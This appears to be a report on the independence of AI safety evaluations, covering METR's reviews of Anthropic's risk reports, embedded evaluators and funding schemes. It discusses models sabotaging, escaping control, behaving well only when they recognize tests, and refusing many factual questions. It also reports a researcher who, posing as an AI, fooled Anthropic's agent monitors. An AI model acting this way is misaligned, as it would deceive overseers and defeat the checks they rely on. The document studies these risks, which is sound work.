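In medicine, finance and pollution audits, findings tended to favour whoever paid for the work or employed the people doing it, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of an interested source. But the effects ranged from a fifth of a rating category to the falsification of more than a quarter of pollution readings, so none of these figures can be used to decide how much to discount AI developers' safety claims.

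The effect could be larger in AI because developers set their own test procedures and limits, which leaves much more room for bias in test design. In Gujarat, auditors and the colleges that checked them used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set the limit. A self-assessment also lacks even the weak separation between a company and the auditor it hires. Other differences suggest a smaller effect. AI developers sometimes gain from alarming results, which drug companies and polluters rarely do, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests after release. Gujarat's audit market was also badly corrupted before the experiment began, and no comparable corruption is known in AI testing.

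The medical evidence on selective reporting may be the most relevant, but nobody can yet do a similar study of AI. Turner and colleagues needed a complete file of drug trials, and no regulator holds a complete file of AI developers' tests. Statistical methods exist for finding selective reporting from published results alone, but in 2008 Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect it or rule it out. Before researchers examined the FDA's files, a doctor reading the journals could have said there was no proof that bad results for antidepressants were being hidden. The lack of proof that AI developers hide bad results is therefore weak evidence that they don't.

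If several developers cooperated, researchers could apply the antidepressant study's method to AI safety tests. The developers would give them logs of every safety test, including abandoned ones, that they had run on a set of models, and the researchers would compare the logs with the system cards. This would measure how selectively developers report, but not whether they choose easier tests than a disinterested evaluator would.

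Finding out whether a financial stake changes the findings of AI safety evaluations would take an experiment like Gujarat's. The colleges there could measure a chimney's actual emissions, but nobody has an independent measurement of how dangerous a model is. The organizers could create one by training models to have a known but harmless ability that is hard to draw out, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They would then assign each model at random to the developer's own staff, to an outside team that the developer chose and paid, or to an outside team chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund. All the teams would have the same access, time and budget, and would design their own tests. The organizers would compare how often each group declared the ability absent when it was present. Gujarat's experiment combined re-tests with other changes, so to separate the effect of re-tests, the organizers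 would tell a random half of the teams in each group to expect a surprise re-test. They could also give the same results to several teams and see whether the developer's staff drew more reassuring conclusions than the outside teams did.

The number of evaluations needed depends on the size of the effect. If teams with a financial stake wrongly cleared 29% of the models and teams without one about 5%, as in Gujarat before and after the reform, roughly 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference were as small as Cochrane's, say 64% against 50%, each group would need about 210. The true numbers would be higher because evaluations of similar models tend to succeed or fail together. Developers release few frontier models a year, so the organizers would have to train most of the test models themselves.

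## Whether frontier developers' published evidence supports their conclusions

Outsiders rarely see enough of a developer's evidence to judge its conclusions, but METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports together with material that Anthropic did not publish. METR released its first such review in October 2025 and four more by November 2026. The reviewers often judge whether a conclusion is right separately from whether Anthropic gave good reasons for it.

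### Two reports on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's current models was "very low, but not fully negligible". They considered nine ways it could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or escaping the company's control. They also gave three general reasons for reassurance about Claude Opus 4, the main model they examined:

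- it often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes;
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks;
- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted copy of the risk report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its tests of the model's behavior. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It then interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, and METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

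METR agreed that the risk was low and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to show it. It still listed nine minor problems and three significant ones after Anthropic had revised the report to deal with others. METR called a problem significant if it made some claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the main conclusion.

Some of the evidence had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. Anthropic cited how easily the model could be tricked into breaking its rules as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with being capable. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought the flaw was so broad and easy to trigger that these trials were little evidence that auditors would catch a subtle one.

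A more serious criticism concerned Claude Opus 4's written reasoning. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic expected any strategy for hiding bad motives to show up there. METR objected that a model might learn not to write about such motives without ever planning to hide them. This would be more likely if its training had discouraged it from writing certain things there. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader with only the report could not have found this mistake, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

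In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted version of a similar report, this time on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again had access to the unredacted text, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was more critical of the reasoning than before, and thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

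METR (2026) used evidence beyond what Anthropic gave it. It had estimated the length of software tasks the model could complete, and had preliminary results from several of its own unreleased tests. It also considered that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and said it would otherwise have been less confident.

Those weeks of use are evidence about the model, but they can't help justify the decision to release it, because Anthropic had to make that decision first. They are also fairly weak evidence about sabotage. If a dangerous model would cause a noticeable incident in 10% of weeks, it would still have a 66% chance of causing none in four weeks, so a month without incidents should reduce the odds of danger by only about a third. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no noticeable incidents in that time.

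### Tests that a model recognizes

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass its safety tests and still misbehave in real use.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of the situations it believes are real, and its developer tests it in twenty invented situations. If the model believes they are all real, it has about a 1% chance of a perfect record. If it recognizes nine out of ten as tests and behaves well in those, its overall rate of misbehavior falls to 2%, and its chance of a perfect record rises to 67%. A published perfect record would look the same in both cases, but it would be strong evidence of safety in the first and weak evidence in the second.

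Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. But METR argued in its 2025 review that a model might learn to recognize tests without using written reasoning, so the number of such remarks is only a minimum for how often the model recognizes a test. METR recommended measuring how well a model can tell tests from real use, ideally after training it specifically to do this, to better estimate the upper limit of this ability.

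One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Outside evaluators with no stake in the result have the same problem, because a model can recognize an artificial test no matter who wrote it.

### A true conclusion with a weak argument

METR was much harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which called the risk of a catastrophe very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR had again seen non-public material and agreed with this conclusion, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

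Part of the argument rested on a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought that the survey had too few participants, that the answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic should have framed the questions differently. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The number of participants matters even when they all agree. If twenty randomly chosen employees all say that a model could not do their job, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think that it could do theirs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

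Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This may have made no difference, but the person who didn't answer could have said "yes", and a single "yes" can matter a great deal in a survey about what a model can do, because the person who gives it may have found a use for the model that nobody else has tried.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the research itself. Anthropic proposed changes to the report after receiving these criticisms. METR considered the changes in an updated review but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

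METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion for other reasons. By May it had results from its own evaluations of the model, and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. These reasons are not conclusive either, since a company could automate some of its research without telling anyone, but METR thought them better than Anthropic's.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it doesn't justify it. Suppose an engineer miscalculates and concludes that a bridge will hold a ten-tonne truck. The truck crosses safely because the builders made the bridge stronger than it needed to be. The calculation still wasn't a good reason to believe the bridge would hold, and using the same calculation for a forty-tonne truck could get someone killed.

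AI developers reuse their evaluation methods on increasingly capable models. Their correct conclusions so far don't show that the methods work, because a company that always rated the risk "low" could have been right just as often. Showing that a method works requires testing it on cases where the correct answer might have been different.

### The threshold for doubling the pace of research

By the summer of 2026, it was less clear whether the published evidence supported developers' conclusions. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on July 15, including one that only its staff used. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorses Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR, which had read a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data, thought it plausible that the models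 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) appears to describe this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. A model crosses the threshold if the company observes or expects its models' abilities to be improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

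The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

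Anthropic's public statement was probably true by its own estimate, because the central estimate was below two and more likely too high than too low. But "not yet by a factor of 2" did not convey that the company thought the statement might well be wrong. The omission matters more here than it would have in February, because the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold and concerned the kind of partial acceleration that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

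Later evidence has made it more likely that Anthropic has reached the threshold. Most of the team behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although Brinsa reports that neither 1.3 times nor three times would have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks that it already has.

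### What is known about other developers

The faults described here are in Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic let METR review them. METR has published no comparable series of reviews of another company's risk reports. Readers who judged developers by the number of documented faults would therefore think worst of the one that accepted the most scrutiny, and would find no such faults for a company that published no risk reports.

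Anthropic also had some control over which criticisms became public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a relatively light review based only on the company's internal report, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of their text. Anthropic removed nothing, but readers who see only the published reviews can't be sure that they are typical of what reviewers would find at a company less willing to hear criticism.

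METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which also covers Google, Meta and OpenAI, assesses the danger of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. METR did the assessment between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior (METR, 2026). Playing the part of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. As with the February report, the reassuring conclusion survived, but it depended on models having to plan in writing, not on the monitors being hard to fool.

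In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers in less depth. Seven experts on AI research and governance graded the companies' safety practices on evidence available by June 3, 2026. Most of this evidence was public, but five of the companies also answered a survey. One set of grades is for risk assessment, which includes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to draw them out and whether it lets outsiders test its models or review its evaluations:

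| Developer | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F |

The experts criticized xAI for providing no data on whether its models could do AI research, and for having no procedure linking its thresholds to its release decisions. Without such a procedure, even a correct test result would have no definite effect on what the company did. Several companies with better grades also lacked numerical thresholds or fully independent audits.

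These grades describe how well companies assess and report risk, not how dangerous their models are, so a company with harmless models could fail because it tested and published little. The institute also has its own opinions, and another part of the index considers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a question of policy, not evidence. The criteria for risk assessment are less open to this objection. The index also supports the point about scrutiny, because Anthropic received the highest overall grade even though METR has documented its faults most thoroughly.

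Earlier reports were weaker in some respects. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined test reports from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies often published results that looked worrying, particularly on biological weapons and hacking, then concluded without explaining why that their models were not too dangerous. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were not trying hard enough to draw out their models' abilities, and were disclosing too little for outsiders to tell how much difference this made. Anthropic's more recent reports contain a long written argument, so METR could identify exactly where it went wrong.

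Selective reporting is better documented in developers' claims about performance than in their claims about safety. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead would usually be genuine. The site's operators disputed some of the study's claims.

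The study shows that at least some developers will choose which results to publish when the rules permit it. It doesn't show that they would do the same with tests for dangerous abilities, because a favorable ranking is advertising and the site allowed the private tests. However, no rule requires developers to publish every safety test they run.

### Bias, haste or immature science

A developer's argument for safety may be weak because the developer's interests biased its judgment, because its staff were rushed, or because nobody yet knows how to do the work well. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. For example, more time would help rushed staff but do little to correct bias.

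Much of what METR criticized stems from immature science, and a team with nothing to gain would probably have produced an imperfect argument too. No company or outside evaluator has a reliable way to stop models from recognizing tests. METR itself relied partly on a few uneventful weeks of public use, and when it later studied the pace of research at Anthropic, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

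Haste explains simple mistakes, such as counting a blank answer as a negative one, better than the limits of current science do. Anthropic's first answer about the pressure on its model's reasoning looks like a similar mistake. So does the absence of a biological weapons filter from some platforms for eleven months, which The Next Web reported. Anthropic investigated the pressure on the reasoning when METR asked, and it disclosed the missing filter itself. This is some evidence against deliberate deception, but weaker evidence against unconscious bias, because a biased developer may still correct an error once it comes to light.

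All three mistakes made the risk look smaller than the evidence warranted. If careless errors were equally likely to understate or overstate the risk, all three would understate it one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. Reviewers may also be more likely to notice errors that understate the risk, because they are looking for places where an argument that the risk is low might be too optimistic.

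Haste alone can also bias results. If someone at Anthropic had accidentally counted the blank answer as a "yes", a colleague would probably have questioned it, but a mistaken "no" fits what everyone expects. Even if the errors are random at first, the ones left uncorrected will mostly be reassuring.

The difference between the two versions of the August report is harder to explain by haste or immature science, because Anthropic had already written the more careful version. It may have wanted to keep its exact estimate from competitors, but it's hard to see how they could have made much use of an admission that the factor might exceed two. But Anthropic's interests did not all favor the lower figure. A company preparing to sell shares might want investors to know how fast it is improving, and Anthropic soon told them it was close to the threshold. The omission is therefore modest evidence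 that the company's position affected what it published, though it is stronger evidence than the survey error, which could have been a writing mistake.

Researchers could separate these explanations by studying errors more systematically, but they would have to search as hard for errors that exaggerate the risk as for errors that understate it. If 80% of developers' errors understated the risk, a sample of about twenty would usually be enough to show that the imbalance was not chance. This would show that the reports were biased, but not whether staff made more errors that understated the risk or caught fewer of them.

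A company could test whether its staff miss mistakes because they are rushed or because they trust welcome results too easily. Before staff checked a draft, the company would plant mistakes in it, half making the model look safer and half making it look more dangerous. If staff were only rushed, they would miss about as many of one kind as of the other, and would catch more of both if they had another week. If they trusted welcome results too easily, they would miss more of the mistakes that made the model look safer.

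Giving the same evidence to several outside teams would help to show whether immature science is the main reason for developers' unsupported conclusions. It would be if the teams relied on equally weak surveys and trusted the same unreliable tests. An outside body could also compare private drafts of risk reports with the published versions, and count how often the companies removed reasons for doubt and how often they removed reasons for confidence.

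## How independent outside evaluators are, and whether their findings are acted on

METR's reviewers found faults in Anthropic's risk reports that ordinary readers could not have found, so outside evaluation can add a good deal to self-assessment.

But an outside evaluator can still depend on the developer in at least four ways:

- financially, if the developer pays the evaluator or gives it something valuable;
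- socially, if the evaluator's staff are friends, partners or likely future colleagues of the developer's staff;
- editorially, if the developer can change, delay or block what the evaluator publishes;
- for access and scope, if the developer decides what the evaluator may examine and can end the arrangement.

An evaluator can be independent in some ways but not others. A large accounting firm might be able to lose one client's fees without much harm but be unable to publish anything without that client's permission. A nonprofit might take no money from AI companies and publish what it likes, but see only what the companies choose to show it.

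### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own standard of independence, which is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

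Six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had less editorial independence in its lighter review of one section of the August risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depends on the missing material.

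Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises harder questions about money. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

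Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. When it announced this, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Under an earlier partnership, the two companies agreed to invest together in a center inside Accenture that designs new products for Accenture's clients.

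Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so it could do without Anthropic's fees more easily than a small evaluator could. But the fees may matter much more to Faculty, whose staff will lead the work. Accenture also helps its clients use Claude, and a finding that Claude was dangerous would hurt that business. Accenture does have a reason to find serious faults before its clients do, but the arrangement still fits badly with Anthropic's own standard of independence.

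OpenAI has also let outsiders work inside the company, including the METR and Redwood Research employees who tried to defeat its monitoring. In November 2025, OpenAI said that it offers to pay outside testers or cover their costs of using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Before testers publish, it checks their work for confidential material and factual errors. The promise about payment rules out the crudest kind of influence, but OpenAI can still choose a different tester next time.

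### The case against METR

The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, and makes four main objections.

The most serious conflict of interest is social. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

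METR is also small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic is doing.

METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also links METR's grant funding to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and that program gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

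Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank can't remove them.

METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim to audit anyone or provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free model access as an example. She also said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but the policy on METR's website is stricter and rules out donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

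Gyges is right about the comparison with banks, because an evaluator the developer can send away at any time has much less power than a regulator. The objection about staffing is weaker, because although thirty-five people can't watch a whole company, a few can investigate one question well. One METR researcher, for example, found ways to fool Anthropic's monitoring software in only several weeks. The objection about grants seems weaker still, since donors two steps removed would need some way to influence the evaluator.

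METR's published work is some evidence about the social objection. METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in every review described so far. This is weak evidence about its independence, because an evaluator would probably agree whether it was too friendly or Anthropic was right. The criticisms are more informative. A very friendly evaluator would be unlikely to write, as METR did, that a company's evidence was inadequate or that its models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not. But friendship could still have softened the criticisms or led the reviewers to overlook other problems.

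Other critics object to evaluators' ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people who worry about AI catastrophes. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing models.

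Friendship with developers would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while membership of a movement that fears AI would tend to make it alarmist. An organization could have both influences, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Readers could ask which one might have affected a particular finding. If METR reports that a risk is low, for example, friendship with developers might have influenced the finding, but fear of AI probably did not.

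Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, offers a different answer to doubts about evaluators, including METR, where Cotra works. Cotra argues that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie. The proposal also depends on companies letting evaluators publish the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research.

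### Working inside the company

Embedding auditors in a company gives them more access to its staff but can make it harder for them to stay socially independent. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor overwhelmed with a million documents can do no more than one who has none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he warns that auditors who have a desk in the office and join the staff for drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticize their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

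A company and its evaluator could reduce the problem by splitting the evaluation between two teams. One would collect evidence inside the company, and the other would interpret it without ever meeting the company's staff. The second team would miss some of what people learn from informal conversation, but it could send the first team back with questions.

Embedding evaluators inside a company may also affect the tests themselves. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models change their behavior depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a model may treat an evaluator who uses the company's internal tools as an employee. Tests run inside the company could then make the model seem slightly safer than it is, even if the evaluator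 is impartial. Evaluators could check for this by running the same tests from an ordinary customer's account.

### The Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It asks for at least five things:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. They should not belong to a frontier developer, do other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on their findings.
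- Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only certain interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
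- Evaluators should have protection against retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition because it does so much other business with Anthropic. METR comes closer to meeting it, although its free model access is a form of support that a company could withdraw if offended. Anthropic goes some way towards meeting the second condition by working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet while a developer can end an evaluator's access, because secure funding is of limited use to an evaluator without access to the models.

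The Forum wants conditions like these standardized and enforced. Its example is AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, and it lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce and SecureBio among the standard's early users. With a common standard, small evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate with much larger companies one at a time, and readers could more easily see which terms a company had refused. But the standard is voluntary, and a company that dislikes it can look for an evaluator who doesn't insist on it.

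Many of the signatories work for evaluation organizations, which would gain business if every frontier developer embedded several evaluators. Readers therefore have reason to question more closely whether the conditions are needed, but each condition addresses a problem that critics with no commercial interest have also described.

### Whether developers act on findings

Even a completely independent evaluator may achieve little if the developer ignores its findings. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of how developers responded to such findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

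Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that they came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding.

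The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Developers may have ignored fewer than 86% of the serious findings. A company might fix a flaw without announcing it, perhaps because describing the fix would help attackers. It might also have found the flaw itself and seen no reason to credit anyone else, or corrected it in the next model as part of a larger change. The researchers may also have judged the responses to some of the 154 findings too vague or too small to count.

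Companies documented a response to 14% of the significant findings, but they may have acted on others without documenting the action or crediting the finding. If they documented and credited every action, they acted on only 14%. If they did so for one action in five, they acted on about 70%. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The set of reports could also make developers look worse or better than they are. An evaluator with early access to a model may report a flaw privately, and the company may fix it before anyone publishes, so some of the most successful evaluations never lead to a negative public finding. But confidentiality agreements may have kept some unfixed flaws out of the reports.

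A documented response also doesn't show that the problem is gone, because a company can add a safeguard that doesn't work. For this reason, the Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for verification and follow-up as well as for responses. They base this on a comparison with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transportation. Casper also signed the Forum's letter, which publicly supported stronger outside evaluation, before the study appeared. That matters a little, because deciding whether a response is proportionate takes judgment.

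The study's definition of a response leaves out revisions to risk reports, which Anthropic has clearly made or proposed after criticism from METR. Such revisions make a company's argument more accurate, but they don't make its models safer. Evaluators who mainly review arguments could therefore greatly influence what a company writes while having very little effect on what it does.

Even if developers are fixing most of the flaws, the public can't tell if the fixes are undocumented. People deciding whether to rely on a model then have no more assurance than if the developer had only promised to fix the flaws.

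### Who could choose and pay evaluators

If the problem is that developers choose and pay their evaluators, someone else could choose and pay them instead. Each of the main proposals for this removes one conflict of interest but leaves or adds another.

| Arrangement | Interest it removes | Interest it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a particular client | The preferences of whoever controls the pool |
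| Government evaluators | Dependence on developers' fees | Political pressure and hopes for a national AI industry |
| Licensed private verifiers | The freedom to sell certificates without any standards | Competition for developers' business |
| Insurers | A certifier's indifference to the cost of mistakes | Indifference to losses the insurer won't have to pay |
| Rival developers | The wish to see one's own model pass | The wish to harm a competitor, or to avoid provoking one |

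Pooled funding resembles the Gujarat pollution experiment, in which auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. Developers could pay into the fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent board could assign evaluators to them by lottery. If the companies appointed the board, though, it would have little reason to favor strict evaluators, because the companies employing its members would not want them. Philanthropists could pay instead, as they largely do for METR, but evaluators would then have a reason to please donors with strong views about AI.

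Government evaluators can have a legal right to see the evidence, which no private body has. Without that right, officials have to ask for it. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the unredacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information could help other developers. White accepted that redaction makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

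Governments also have reasons to be lenient with AI companies, which may be important to the economy and may sell to the government. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies should agree among themselves on what they want. A government evaluator under such an administration might be independent of the companies but have little political support for criticizing them.

Among proposals for outside evaluation, licensing private verifiers has advanced furthest in law. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the usual plan, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations that compete to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose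 certificates would help companies in court. A similar bill failed in California.

Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than government agencies do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. But developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. If a developer could apply to one verifier after another until it got a certificate, it would have the same advantage as a developer that ran several tests and published only the best result. Requiring developers to disclose every refusal would help, and assigning verifiers by lottery would help more.

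Competition among verifiers could also lower standards, even if every verifier were honest, because developers would give more work to the ones with quicker or milder methods, as drug companies once did with researchers.

AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to test carefully and to charge dangerous companies more. This should work best for accidents of moderate size. It should work less well for catastrophes, the subject of most frontier safety claims, because the damage can far exceed what the insurer must pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage and the insurer must pay at most $10 billion of it. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $100 million. It would be unwilling to spend more than that on prevention, even though prevention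 might be worth a hundred times as much to society.

Rival developers know how to test frontier models and have no wish to flatter each other. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran in-house alignment tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

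Both companies therefore published some unflattering results about the other, though each also stood to gain from doing so. The exercise doesn't show how rivals would behave if a result could stop a release. They might exaggerate each other's faults, or tacitly agree to be lenient because each would soon be testing the other. They also share an interest in persuading governments that the industry doesn't need regulation. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. That would make tacit agreement less likely, but some people told Curi that such fierce competitors were unlikely to cooperate. Rivals are especially badly placed to examine anything confidential because, as Cotra notes, competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private.

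Each of these arrangements leaves evaluators with some interest in the result, so it would be sensible to combine evaluators whose interests conflict. For example, an insurer that will pay for accidents has little reason to go along with a government that wants its favored domestic developer to look safe. But adding evaluators helps much less if they all rely on the same evidence from the developer.

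### How much assurance an audit gives

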